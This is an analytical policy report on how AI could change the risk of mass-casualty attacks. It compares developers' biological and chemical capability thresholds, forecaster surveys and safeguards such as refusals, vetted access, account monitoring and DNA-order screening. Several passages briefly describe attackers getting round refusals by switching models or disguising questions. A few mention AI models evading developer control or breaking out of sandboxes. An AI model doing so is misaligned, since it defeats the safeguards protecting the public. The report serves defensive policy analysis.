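*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether smaller wars make catastrophes more likely as AI improves. It discusses states and insurgent groups, and treats terrorism risk as the product of attempt rate, success rate and severity. The researchers judged which way each factor would move without assigning numbers, using standard phrases from British intelligence assessments, such as "realistic possibility".

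They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success. A would-be attacker could work alone and still get advice as flexible as a human adviser's. They see only a realistic possibility that attacks would become deadlier, because the physical obstacles remain.

War zones provide practical experience of using weapons against an enemy who responds, which Kempkey and colleagues think AI can't supply. They expect this experience to make terrorists more successful but not more numerous. One of their examples is Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. That case involved the spread of human skill rather than AI knowledge. Boko Haram's AI units, which have visiting trainers, suggest that the two can spread together.

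Organised groups have an advantage here because they are more likely than lone individuals to have members with experience of war. But Kempkey and colleagues stress that they judge only the direction of each change, not its size. They also assume that such groups will get access to sufficiently capable AI. Their model can explain why groups might gain, but it can't show whether they would gain more than individuals.

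### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey, published in July 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent. This figure covers accidents as well as attacks, and states and groups as well as individuals, so it isn't surprising that it is higher than Righetti's 0.15 per cent, even though his threshold is only 10,000 deaths.

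The median expert raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already five times their baseline.

Parry and colleagues, also at the institute, later surveyed 77 people in connection with the Massachusetts trial, and the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Perhaps forecasters had decided that a written test is a weaker sign of danger than they once thought, or perhaps it is easier to name a worrying threshold than to revise a forecast after AI crosses it.

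The experts in the 2025 survey also considered an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year, or 0.4 per cent with safeguards against AI misuse and mandatory screening of customers and orders for synthetic genetic material. The 1.25 per cent is surprisingly low compared with the results of Righetti's model. If half of the science graduates in his model could make a virus, and his other baseline values stayed the same, the chance of an epidemic would be about 2 per cent a year. If half of the "other" people could too, it would be about 8 per cent. The survey's higher death threshold explains some of the difference. The experts may also think that novices would rarely try, or that their attacks would rarely spread.

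Before learning the results of the Massachusetts trial, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks. This was a rare chance to check forecasters' judgement against a result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
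| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, though the groups were too small for these differences to be reliable. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do, which is surprising if laboratory work teaches people how much hands-on skill it takes. But they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected about 2. The later estimate for the core tasks was also about 1.3, so the virologists may have misjudged the difficulty of the work more than the value of the AI.

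Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new forecasts, having seen the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. The forecasts also moved closer together. At first, the middle half had ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Some of the agreement may have come from seeing one another's answers, which doesn't by itself make a forecast more accurate.

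The forecasters' answers about hypothetical trials give a clue to who they think causes the risk. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI, against 5 per cent without it, the median forecast would rise from 0.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If 50 per cent succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success and the risk from everyone else stays the same, both answers imply that novices account for about a third of the risk today. A fivefold gain in their success would raise that share to about 70 per cent. This shift is close to the one in Righetti's model, but the estimate relies on group medians, and the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently.

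The forecasters didn't expect such a gain soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6 to 7.5 per cent, which looks overconfident because the trial had just surprised most of the forecasters. The institute's forecasters have now underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

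## Which attackers the developers' safety thresholds have in mind

AI companies have to choose safeguards before releasing each model, so they can't wait for forecasters to agree. Most of the large ones have published capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to help someone do before the company adds stronger protections. Nearly all of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are based on a particular kind of attacker.

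### The wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two such thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a bachelor's degree in science, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top universities.

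OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets its lower threshold with novices in mind. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to anyone with a basic relevant technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model is also Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention, in which case the attacker's skill would hardly matter.

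Other companies set their thresholds differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines the attacker by resources instead of training. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 paired less skilled attackers with known weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled attackers with high-impact weapons, whether new or equivalent to known ones. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set a limit on how often the company's model may answer dangerous questions, whoever asks them.

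| Threshold | Skill and resources | Harm | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Basic technical background; no budget given | Catastrophic damage from known weapons; no number | Filters requests and answers, exempts trusted users, guards against theft of the model |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | At least as bad as COVID-19, from a new weapon | Extends those protections to more uses and advises policymakers |
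| OpenAI High | Basic relevant technical background; no budget given | Thousands dead or gravely injured, from known threats | Requires strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or anyone if the model can do the work alone | Possibly millions of deaths | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Low to medium resources; no skill level given | "Severe", from any CBRN weapon | Requires a case for safety before release, and tighter security |
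| Meta (2025) | Low, moderate or high skill, depending on the weapon | Catastrophic; no number | Withholds the model, or stops development in the worst cases |
| xAI (2025) | Not specified | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

None of the thresholds mentions patience or discipline, although Righetti's model suggests that both greatly affect how many novices would succeed.

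The thresholds also use old baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic judges CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore reach a threshold even if a free model from another developer already offers the same help. The thresholds measure uplift over old tools, not marginal risk. Anthropic may still consider marginal risk when it decides whether to go ahead, but if that consideration plays a major role, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

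Anthropic has changed which attackers its thresholds describe more than once. Its first threshold used to cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well, though it assumed the same basic technical background as the current one. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", so its judgements from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

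OpenAI's framework also sets no threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, listing them instead as a subject for further research. Yet in their large trial of written attack plans, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological attacks, before Amazon changed its model. One trial is a weak reason to change a policy, but it suggests that the gains from AI may not appear first in the areas companies watch most closely.

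### Recent determinations

In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a model as High in biology and chemistry for the first time. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That December, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as still "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, Transformer reported.

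OpenAI has since become more definite. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 conclusion that both models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. thezvi doubts that either deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't confident of this.

These conclusions rely mostly on tests of the model alone. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations. The model scored 78.3 per cent on one test of hazardous knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to estimate what the safety training might be hiding, the score rose to 85 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The model passed such thresholds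 on three of four tests. These tests don't measure what a novice would accomplish with the answers, and trials of novices in laboratories and at computers suggest that it may be much less than the scores imply.

OpenAI has separate tests for the Critical level, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One exercise in the card is relevant to the part of the Critical threshold that needs no expert. An outside firm measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out by itself (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Simulated work leaves out most of the practical problems that people failed to overcome in the Massachusetts trial, so success there would be weak evidence that a model could replace a laboratory worker.

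SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the model's biological ability compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. SecureBio was more concerned that an early version, tested with OpenAI's separate filters turned off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

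A Critical rating in biology might not keep a model off the market. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. By late October it had released another model with that rating to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Constantin reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company is rewriting the framework, so the rules may also change.

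Anthropic's models have probably been past its first threshold, CB-1, since the spring of 2026. *CB Threat Models*, an outsider's summary, says that Claude Mythos Preview likely crossed it and could save even experts substantial time. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations that need them can apply for Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

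In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. To cross it, a model has to stand in for a scarce specialist through the whole development of a new weapon. A model that halved the time a capable team needed to make a known weapon would not count, even if it added a lot of danger.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic says it has "a limited understanding of the threat actors". It attributes this partly to restricted access to information, and adds that it also doesn't know how to translate a model's abilities into real-world risk. Its tests may accurately measure what a model can do, but its choice of which attackers to consider is closer to an educated guess.

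### Novices first, expert teams second

The order of the thresholds makes sense if AI mainly spreads existing skills to more people before it extends what experts can do. Making a known weapon takes less new science than developing a new one, so companies expect a model to help graduates copy old work before it helps specialists do original work. They can then apply moderate safeguards first and leave the most expensive ones for later.

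But the order combines two differences, in the attacker's skill and in the weapon's novelty. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly pair novices with known weapons and experts with new ones. Experts who want to use a known weapon fit neither pair, yet in Righetti's model they account for most of the risk without AI.

In his model, if AI doubled the laboratory success of biologists with doctorates, as he assumes AI coaching would, but did nothing for anyone else, the expected number of attacks would rise by about 70 per cent. A trial of novices would find no uplift, and a test for new weapons might find nothing either, because the weapons in his model are known ones. The 70 per cent figure depends on his disputed assumption that biologists are much more likely than other people to attack.

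The gaps are smaller in practice than in the written thresholds, because a company that adds safeguards usually applies them to everyone. The standard Anthropic recommends after CB-1 is also broader than the threshold itself, since developers should be able to argue convincingly that individual users and fairly small teams, whatever their training, won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as past the first threshold, so the assumed attacker now mainly affects how they design the safeguards and whom they exempt.

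### A trained person alone

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that, on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, its models give the public general insights that help experts while "withholding sufficient detail to prevent novice misuse". This is a reasonable way to keep a model useful to scientists, but a malicious scientist gets the same insights and has the least need for the missing details.

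Anthropic's second threshold also excludes a lone scientist, because it assumes a team with millions of dollars. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a single expert only if they are developing something new. If the US Department of Justice is right about Bruce Ivins, he used a known organism, worked alone and spent almost nothing, so neither threshold would cover him. Google DeepMind's version would cover him better, because it applies to poorly resourced attackers whatever their training. Meta's 2025 list also included highly skilled people using weapons equivalent to known ones.

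Some of the misuse Anthropic has found involves trained people. In September 2026 it blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes them as several scientists and state-backed research groups. This shows that Anthropic monitors for people well above the skill level in CB-1. It doesn't show that scientists are the main danger, because their questions may be easier to recognise than a novice's, and work that could support a weapon may have had another purpose.

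### An untrained group with money

A group with $10 million and no biologists would probably fit the first threshold, since Anthropic includes groups and neither company sets a limit on money. But the tests don't simulate such a group. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the typical participant played a lone attacker with $7,500, and a rich group might get much further with the same advice.

CB-2 does not describe what this group would need either. To make a known weapon, it would need someone it could trust who had ordinary laboratory skills, rather than one of a few hundred leading specialists. Aum Shinrikyo was in a similar position. It was richer and better educated than the attackers in CB-1, but its biological work was far below the standard of the team in CB-2.

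OpenAI's Critical threshold would cover this group if a model could run the whole laboratory process, because the group could then buy most of what it lacked. A model that could do only three-quarters of the work would not reach Critical, even though a rich group might be able to hire someone to do the rest.

### A disturbed person with a conventional weapon

The biological thresholds don't cover the attackers who have used AI most visibly so far. All 12 plots in ICCT's collection involved conventional weapons, and a model could help plan any number of shootings without approaching CB-1 or High. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, and says that other safety measures deal with smaller harms. Anthropic leaves smaller harms to its usage policy.

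This division makes sense because a test of scientific ability would show almost nothing about how much a chatbot could help a gunman. It would be more useful to test whether the chatbot encourages him, helps him plan, or recognises that he is serious. Companies can run such tests, but a model that is poor at biology may still do badly on them. Somebody who read only the capability thresholds could therefore conclude that a model was safe when it posed a danger to the people around a disturbed user.

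### California's definition

California's lawmakers started from the harm and left out the attacker. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

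- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level" describes the help, whoever receives it. The definition would cover help to a teenager, a virologist or a sect, so it leaves no gap between novices and expert teams.

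California's casualty threshold is also far lower than the companies'. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others, by Transformer's count. If an AI model had given Aum expert-level help, the attack would have just passed California's threshold but fallen well short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties. The anthrax letters, with 22 casualties, would be below both.

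But the law has the same gap for conventional weapons as the companies' thresholds. Breivik's attacks killed well over 50 people, yet a chatbot that had helped him choose targets or build his bomb would not meet the definition, because guns and ordinary bombs are not CBRN weapons. The second condition wouldn't apply either, because a human carried out the attacks.

The companies have kept their own definitions alongside California's. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers all CBRN risks, including the radiological and nuclear ones that have no threshold in OpenAI's main framework.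 A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching any of its developer's own thresholds.

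## Restricting access or keeping it broad

A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add protections, but which attackers it stops depends on the kind of protection. A company can refuse requests, check who is asking, keep a model's files private or monitor its users' accounts. A government can control the materials an attacker would need.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block harmful answers. These safeguards stop fewer attackers if those who are refused try another model. Tech Against Terrorism judged that a third of the 27 models it tested gave answers helpful to terrorists. At that rate, someone who asked one of those models at random would have about a 33 per cent chance of getting a helpful answer, and someone who asked three would have about a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one.

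Refusals work best on impatient people. They do much less against an organisation like Boko Haram, whose foreign trainers helped commanders when a chatbot refused to answer. A trained scientist may also avoid refusals by asking questions that look like ordinary work.

Refusing to help a disturbed person may also avoid encouraging them. Specialists who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones, an American magazine, that they were seeing more cases involving chatbots. One had seen about half a dozen recent cases and said that technical information gave insecure people a feeling of power. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for the pattern in which vulnerable people find validation for how they feel and get a plan of action in minutes. These specialists see only people whom somebody has reported, and the cases are confidential, so nobody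 can tell how common the pattern is.

OpenAI has begun to restrict help with conventional attacks too. In autumn 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would no longer reconstruct past mass attacks in detail and would give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if a question seemed harmless, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that if recent conversations showed signs of violence, ChatGPT may also answer innocent-looking questions more cautiously, end the chat or suspend the account. These rules are aimed at would-be gunmen, whom the biological thresholds do not cover. A determined gunman can still find most of this information elsewhere, so the rules probably help more by interrupting conversations than by hiding facts.

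### Identity checks and managed access

Managed access means giving a model's riskier abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI launched its biology model GPT-Rosalind this way in April 2026, offering it to selected businesses (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). In June it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic similarly offers Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users.

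OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for using its general models in biology. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply on their institution's behalf, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The terms also cover misconduct policies, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. For one of its life-sciences programmes, OpenAI also checks a government identity document.

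A disturbed loner with no institution would fail at the first step, as would an untrained group with money, unless it controlled a real research organisation. Someone in Ivins's position would pass. The insider-risk terms are meant for people like him, but they rely on the employer to notice that an employee has become dangerous. If the US Department of Justice is right about Ivins, his army laboratory didn't notice in time.

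The checks also exclude many people who mean no harm. Righetti estimates that about 20 million science graduates could afford to try to engineer a virus, and that even with AI coaching only about 1.2 of them a year would make a serious attempt. A rule that keeps advanced biology help from unvetted graduates would cover nearly 17 million people for each yearly attempt it was meant to prevent. Most of them would never want that help, but independent scientists and people at small institutions might. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

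### Withholding open weights

Refusals, identity checks and monitoring depend on a model running on its developer's computers, so none of them works on an open-weight model that someone runs privately.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should judge open models by their marginal risk. They found that the available research was too weak to establish that risk for most kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2024, when trials by RAND and OpenAI had found no significant gains from AI. Zhang and colleagues have since found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems, so the 2024 finding is now of limited use, though the laboratory evidence has changed less.

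Marginal risk also depends on what other companies do. An open model adds almost no risk if every closed model of the same ability already answers dangerous questions, but it may be the only place to get the answers if the closed models refuse reliably. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, and a new open model could look harmless in a comparison only because the safeguards on other models are poor.

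Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to restriction more generally. They argue that a model often lacks the context to distinguish good uses from bad ones. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from someone who wants to steal passwords. They would put most defences where the harm would happen, as email providers do when they filter messages. They also think that restrictions on the spread of powerful AI would be very hard to enforce, would leave society dependent on a few points of control, and would concentrate power.

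Their argument is persuasive for email fraud, since filters process enormous numbers of attacks and improve with each one. An engineered epidemic would give defenders no such practice, and one failure could kill millions. But defences outside the model, such as controls on genetic material, can apply before anyone falls ill, whichever model an attacker has used.

Some restrictions would survive an open release. David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that developers should leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data. He suspects this is worth doing even though it would make the model less useful for some research. This measure, too, would do more against individuals, because a wealthy group with its own specialists might be able to train the missing knowledge back in, which a loner probably couldn't do.

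Withholding the weights of general models would do less to limit experts, who are the people most able to use biological design tools and can already download many of them. Transformer reports that most of these tools are open source. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, found no correlation between a tool's availability and its potential for misuse, which suggests that developers have not been holding back the riskier ones.

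### Watching accounts and alerting the police

OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it was scanning conversations for signs that users planned to harm others, and that its reviewers might refer an imminent threat to the police, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. Staff on the investigations team wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

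OpenAI says it began revising its criteria for referring accounts months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. About two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a case could now qualify even if the user hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the attacker's account under the new rules. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals, according to TecnoAndroid. If that pace continued for a year, it would be roughly 25 to 50 times the earlier rate.

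Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how many of those reports were useful. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Two cases in Mint's account show how hard it is to judge which users to report. OpenAI reported a teenage student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who had acted out a shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of his school. As far as the employees knew, he hadn't hurt anyone, but that doesn't prove that not reporting him was right.

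False alarms result from the rarity of attackers as much as from errors of judgement. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will attack somebody this year. A filter flags 80 of those 100, and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of everyone else. Of the 5,080 flagged accounts, 98 per cent would belong to people who were not going to attack anyone. If human reviewers dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the police would receive 330 reports, about a quarter of them correct. Real reviewers also dismiss some people who are dangerous, as OpenAI's did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

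Some crimes can be reported on a large scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. But reviewers of that material judge content that already exists, whereas a referral about violence requires predicting what somebody will do. A wrong prediction can do serious harm. OpenAI mentioned the distress that a young person and their family suffer when police arrive unannounced.

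Canadian politicians are deciding how much of this to leave to companies. Under existing privacy law, a company "may" disclose a risk of serious harm but doesn't have to (Global News, *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful outputs, including encouragement of violence, and to publish safety plans. The bill was not yet law in September 2026, when British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). Later that month Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

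Bruno, a cybersecurity specialist, supports the bill but thinks a duty to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. He is equally critical of a private threshold that outsiders can't examine. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, goes further, warning that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same reasoning could extend to email, text messages and stored documents. He would make companies disclose how they decide whether to report, and judge them on whether they followed their own procedures.

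Monitoring is most useful against people who reveal what they intend, and many lone attackers do. It may become less useful as users learn that companies read their conversations, because more careful users will stop confiding or will run an open model. Disorganised people may not bother to evade monitoring, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her. For organised groups, patterns across accounts are a more promising signal, as with the scientists and state-backed research groups that Anthropic blocked in September.

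### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and screening means checking both the order and the customer before making the DNA. American guidance on this was voluntary from 2010. A 2023 presidential order made following it a condition of federal research funding, and a 2025 order reversed that, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system". He explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

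On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that these suppliers must check every customer, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening systems. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

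The US policy on synthetic DNA covers trained scientists at federally funded institutions, the people least likely to be disturbed loners, and leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen all their customers, which would hinder skilled people working alone. Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

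Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close the gap. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter asking Congress for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' self-interest in supporting a rule that another industry would have to follow is a poor reason to dismiss the idea, because leaders in that industry support it too.

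The European Commission has also put screening into a biotechnology proposal, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological risks, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the two figures were independent, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face effective screening 72 per cent of the time. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, and to keep ordering cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

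Screening reaches people whom AI companies can't monitor, including those who use open models. It applies to rich sects as well as individuals, since both need the material. But it wouldn't stop an attacker with a gun. If prosecutors are right about Ivins, it wouldn't have stopped him either, because he already had the organism at work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

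### If individuals are the main danger, or groups

The case for restricting access to AI is strongest if the danger comes from many individuals who are each unlikely to persist. Small obstacles would stop a large share of them, and the police have little chance of finding them in advance, since a person working alone has no accomplices who might reveal the plan. Restriction reduces the number of people able to cause mass casualties without requiring anyone to identify which of them are dangerous.

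If groups are the main danger, restricting AI achieves less, because a group can hire an expert, find a credentialed member, or wait. But groups are easier to detect and stop by other means, since their members may talk or defect, and they move money and buy materials in larger quantities. In the American arrest figures, police caught members of terrorist groups about five times sooner than lone actors. Intelligence work and controls on materials are therefore better suited to stopping groups. This reasoning applies only partly to a trained insider, who has access to materials as a group does but works alone.

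The earlier five-step example had 2,000 attempts by individuals and 100 by groups. Suppose that restricting access takes AI help away from 90 per cent of the individuals and 20 per cent of the groups.

| | Successful individuals | Successful groups | Total | Groups' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 33 | 38 | 87% |
| AI helps with all five steps, no restriction | 156 | 59 | 215 | 28% |
| AI helps with all five steps, restriction | 20 | 54 | 74 | 73% |
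| AI helps with three steps, no restriction | 39 | 47 | 86 | 55% |
| AI helps with three steps, restriction | 8 | 44 | 52 | 84% |

If AI helps with all five steps, restriction cuts successful attacks by about two thirds, and groups carry out 73 per cent of those that remain. Nearly all of the reduction comes from fewer attacks by individuals. If AI helps with only three steps, the reduction is 39 per cent.

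Restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if groups are more dangerous per attempt, but restriction would change what governments should do next. With all five steps, cutting off the last 10 per cent of individuals would prevent about 15 more attacks. Breaking up three in ten of the remaining group plots would prevent about 16, and would work just as well against groups that had never used AI.

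The priorities could reverse if each successful group killed ten times as many people as each successful individual, because the same restriction would then cut deaths by only a quarter. The assumption that restriction works on 90 per cent of individuals may also be too high, since someone who tries several models, or downloads one, isn't effectively restricted. If restriction worked on only 30 per cent of individuals and no groups, successful attacks would fall by about a fifth.

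### The case for broad access

Defenders of broad access can accept these calculations but doubt the numbers they start from. If AI adds little to what people could already do, restricting it would do little to reduce the risk. The Massachusetts trial supports this view, since novices with mid-2025 models were no more likely than others to finish the core tasks. However, the trial's estimate had a wide interval, and models have improved since.

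Restricting access would also cause deaths if it slowed medicine. Righetti's model gives a median of about 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone actors with AI coaching and no new safeguards. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a restriction that delayed treatments enough to add one death for every 5,000 would cause as many deaths as it prevented, even if it worked perfectly. The model's mean is higher, perhaps 30,000 extra deaths, but even that is only one for every 2,000 deaths from all causes.

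Those medical benefits are as speculative as the harms. Axios reported in April 2026 that few AI-designed drugs had reached clinical trials and that no fully AI-designed drug had passed the last phase of testing. Managed access is also meant to keep most of the benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a programme that gives selected developers and governments free access to GPT-Rosalind for work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. Restriction would lose the medical discoveries that unvetted people would have made. That loss might be small, but it might not be if a good idea came from someone outside the large institutions.

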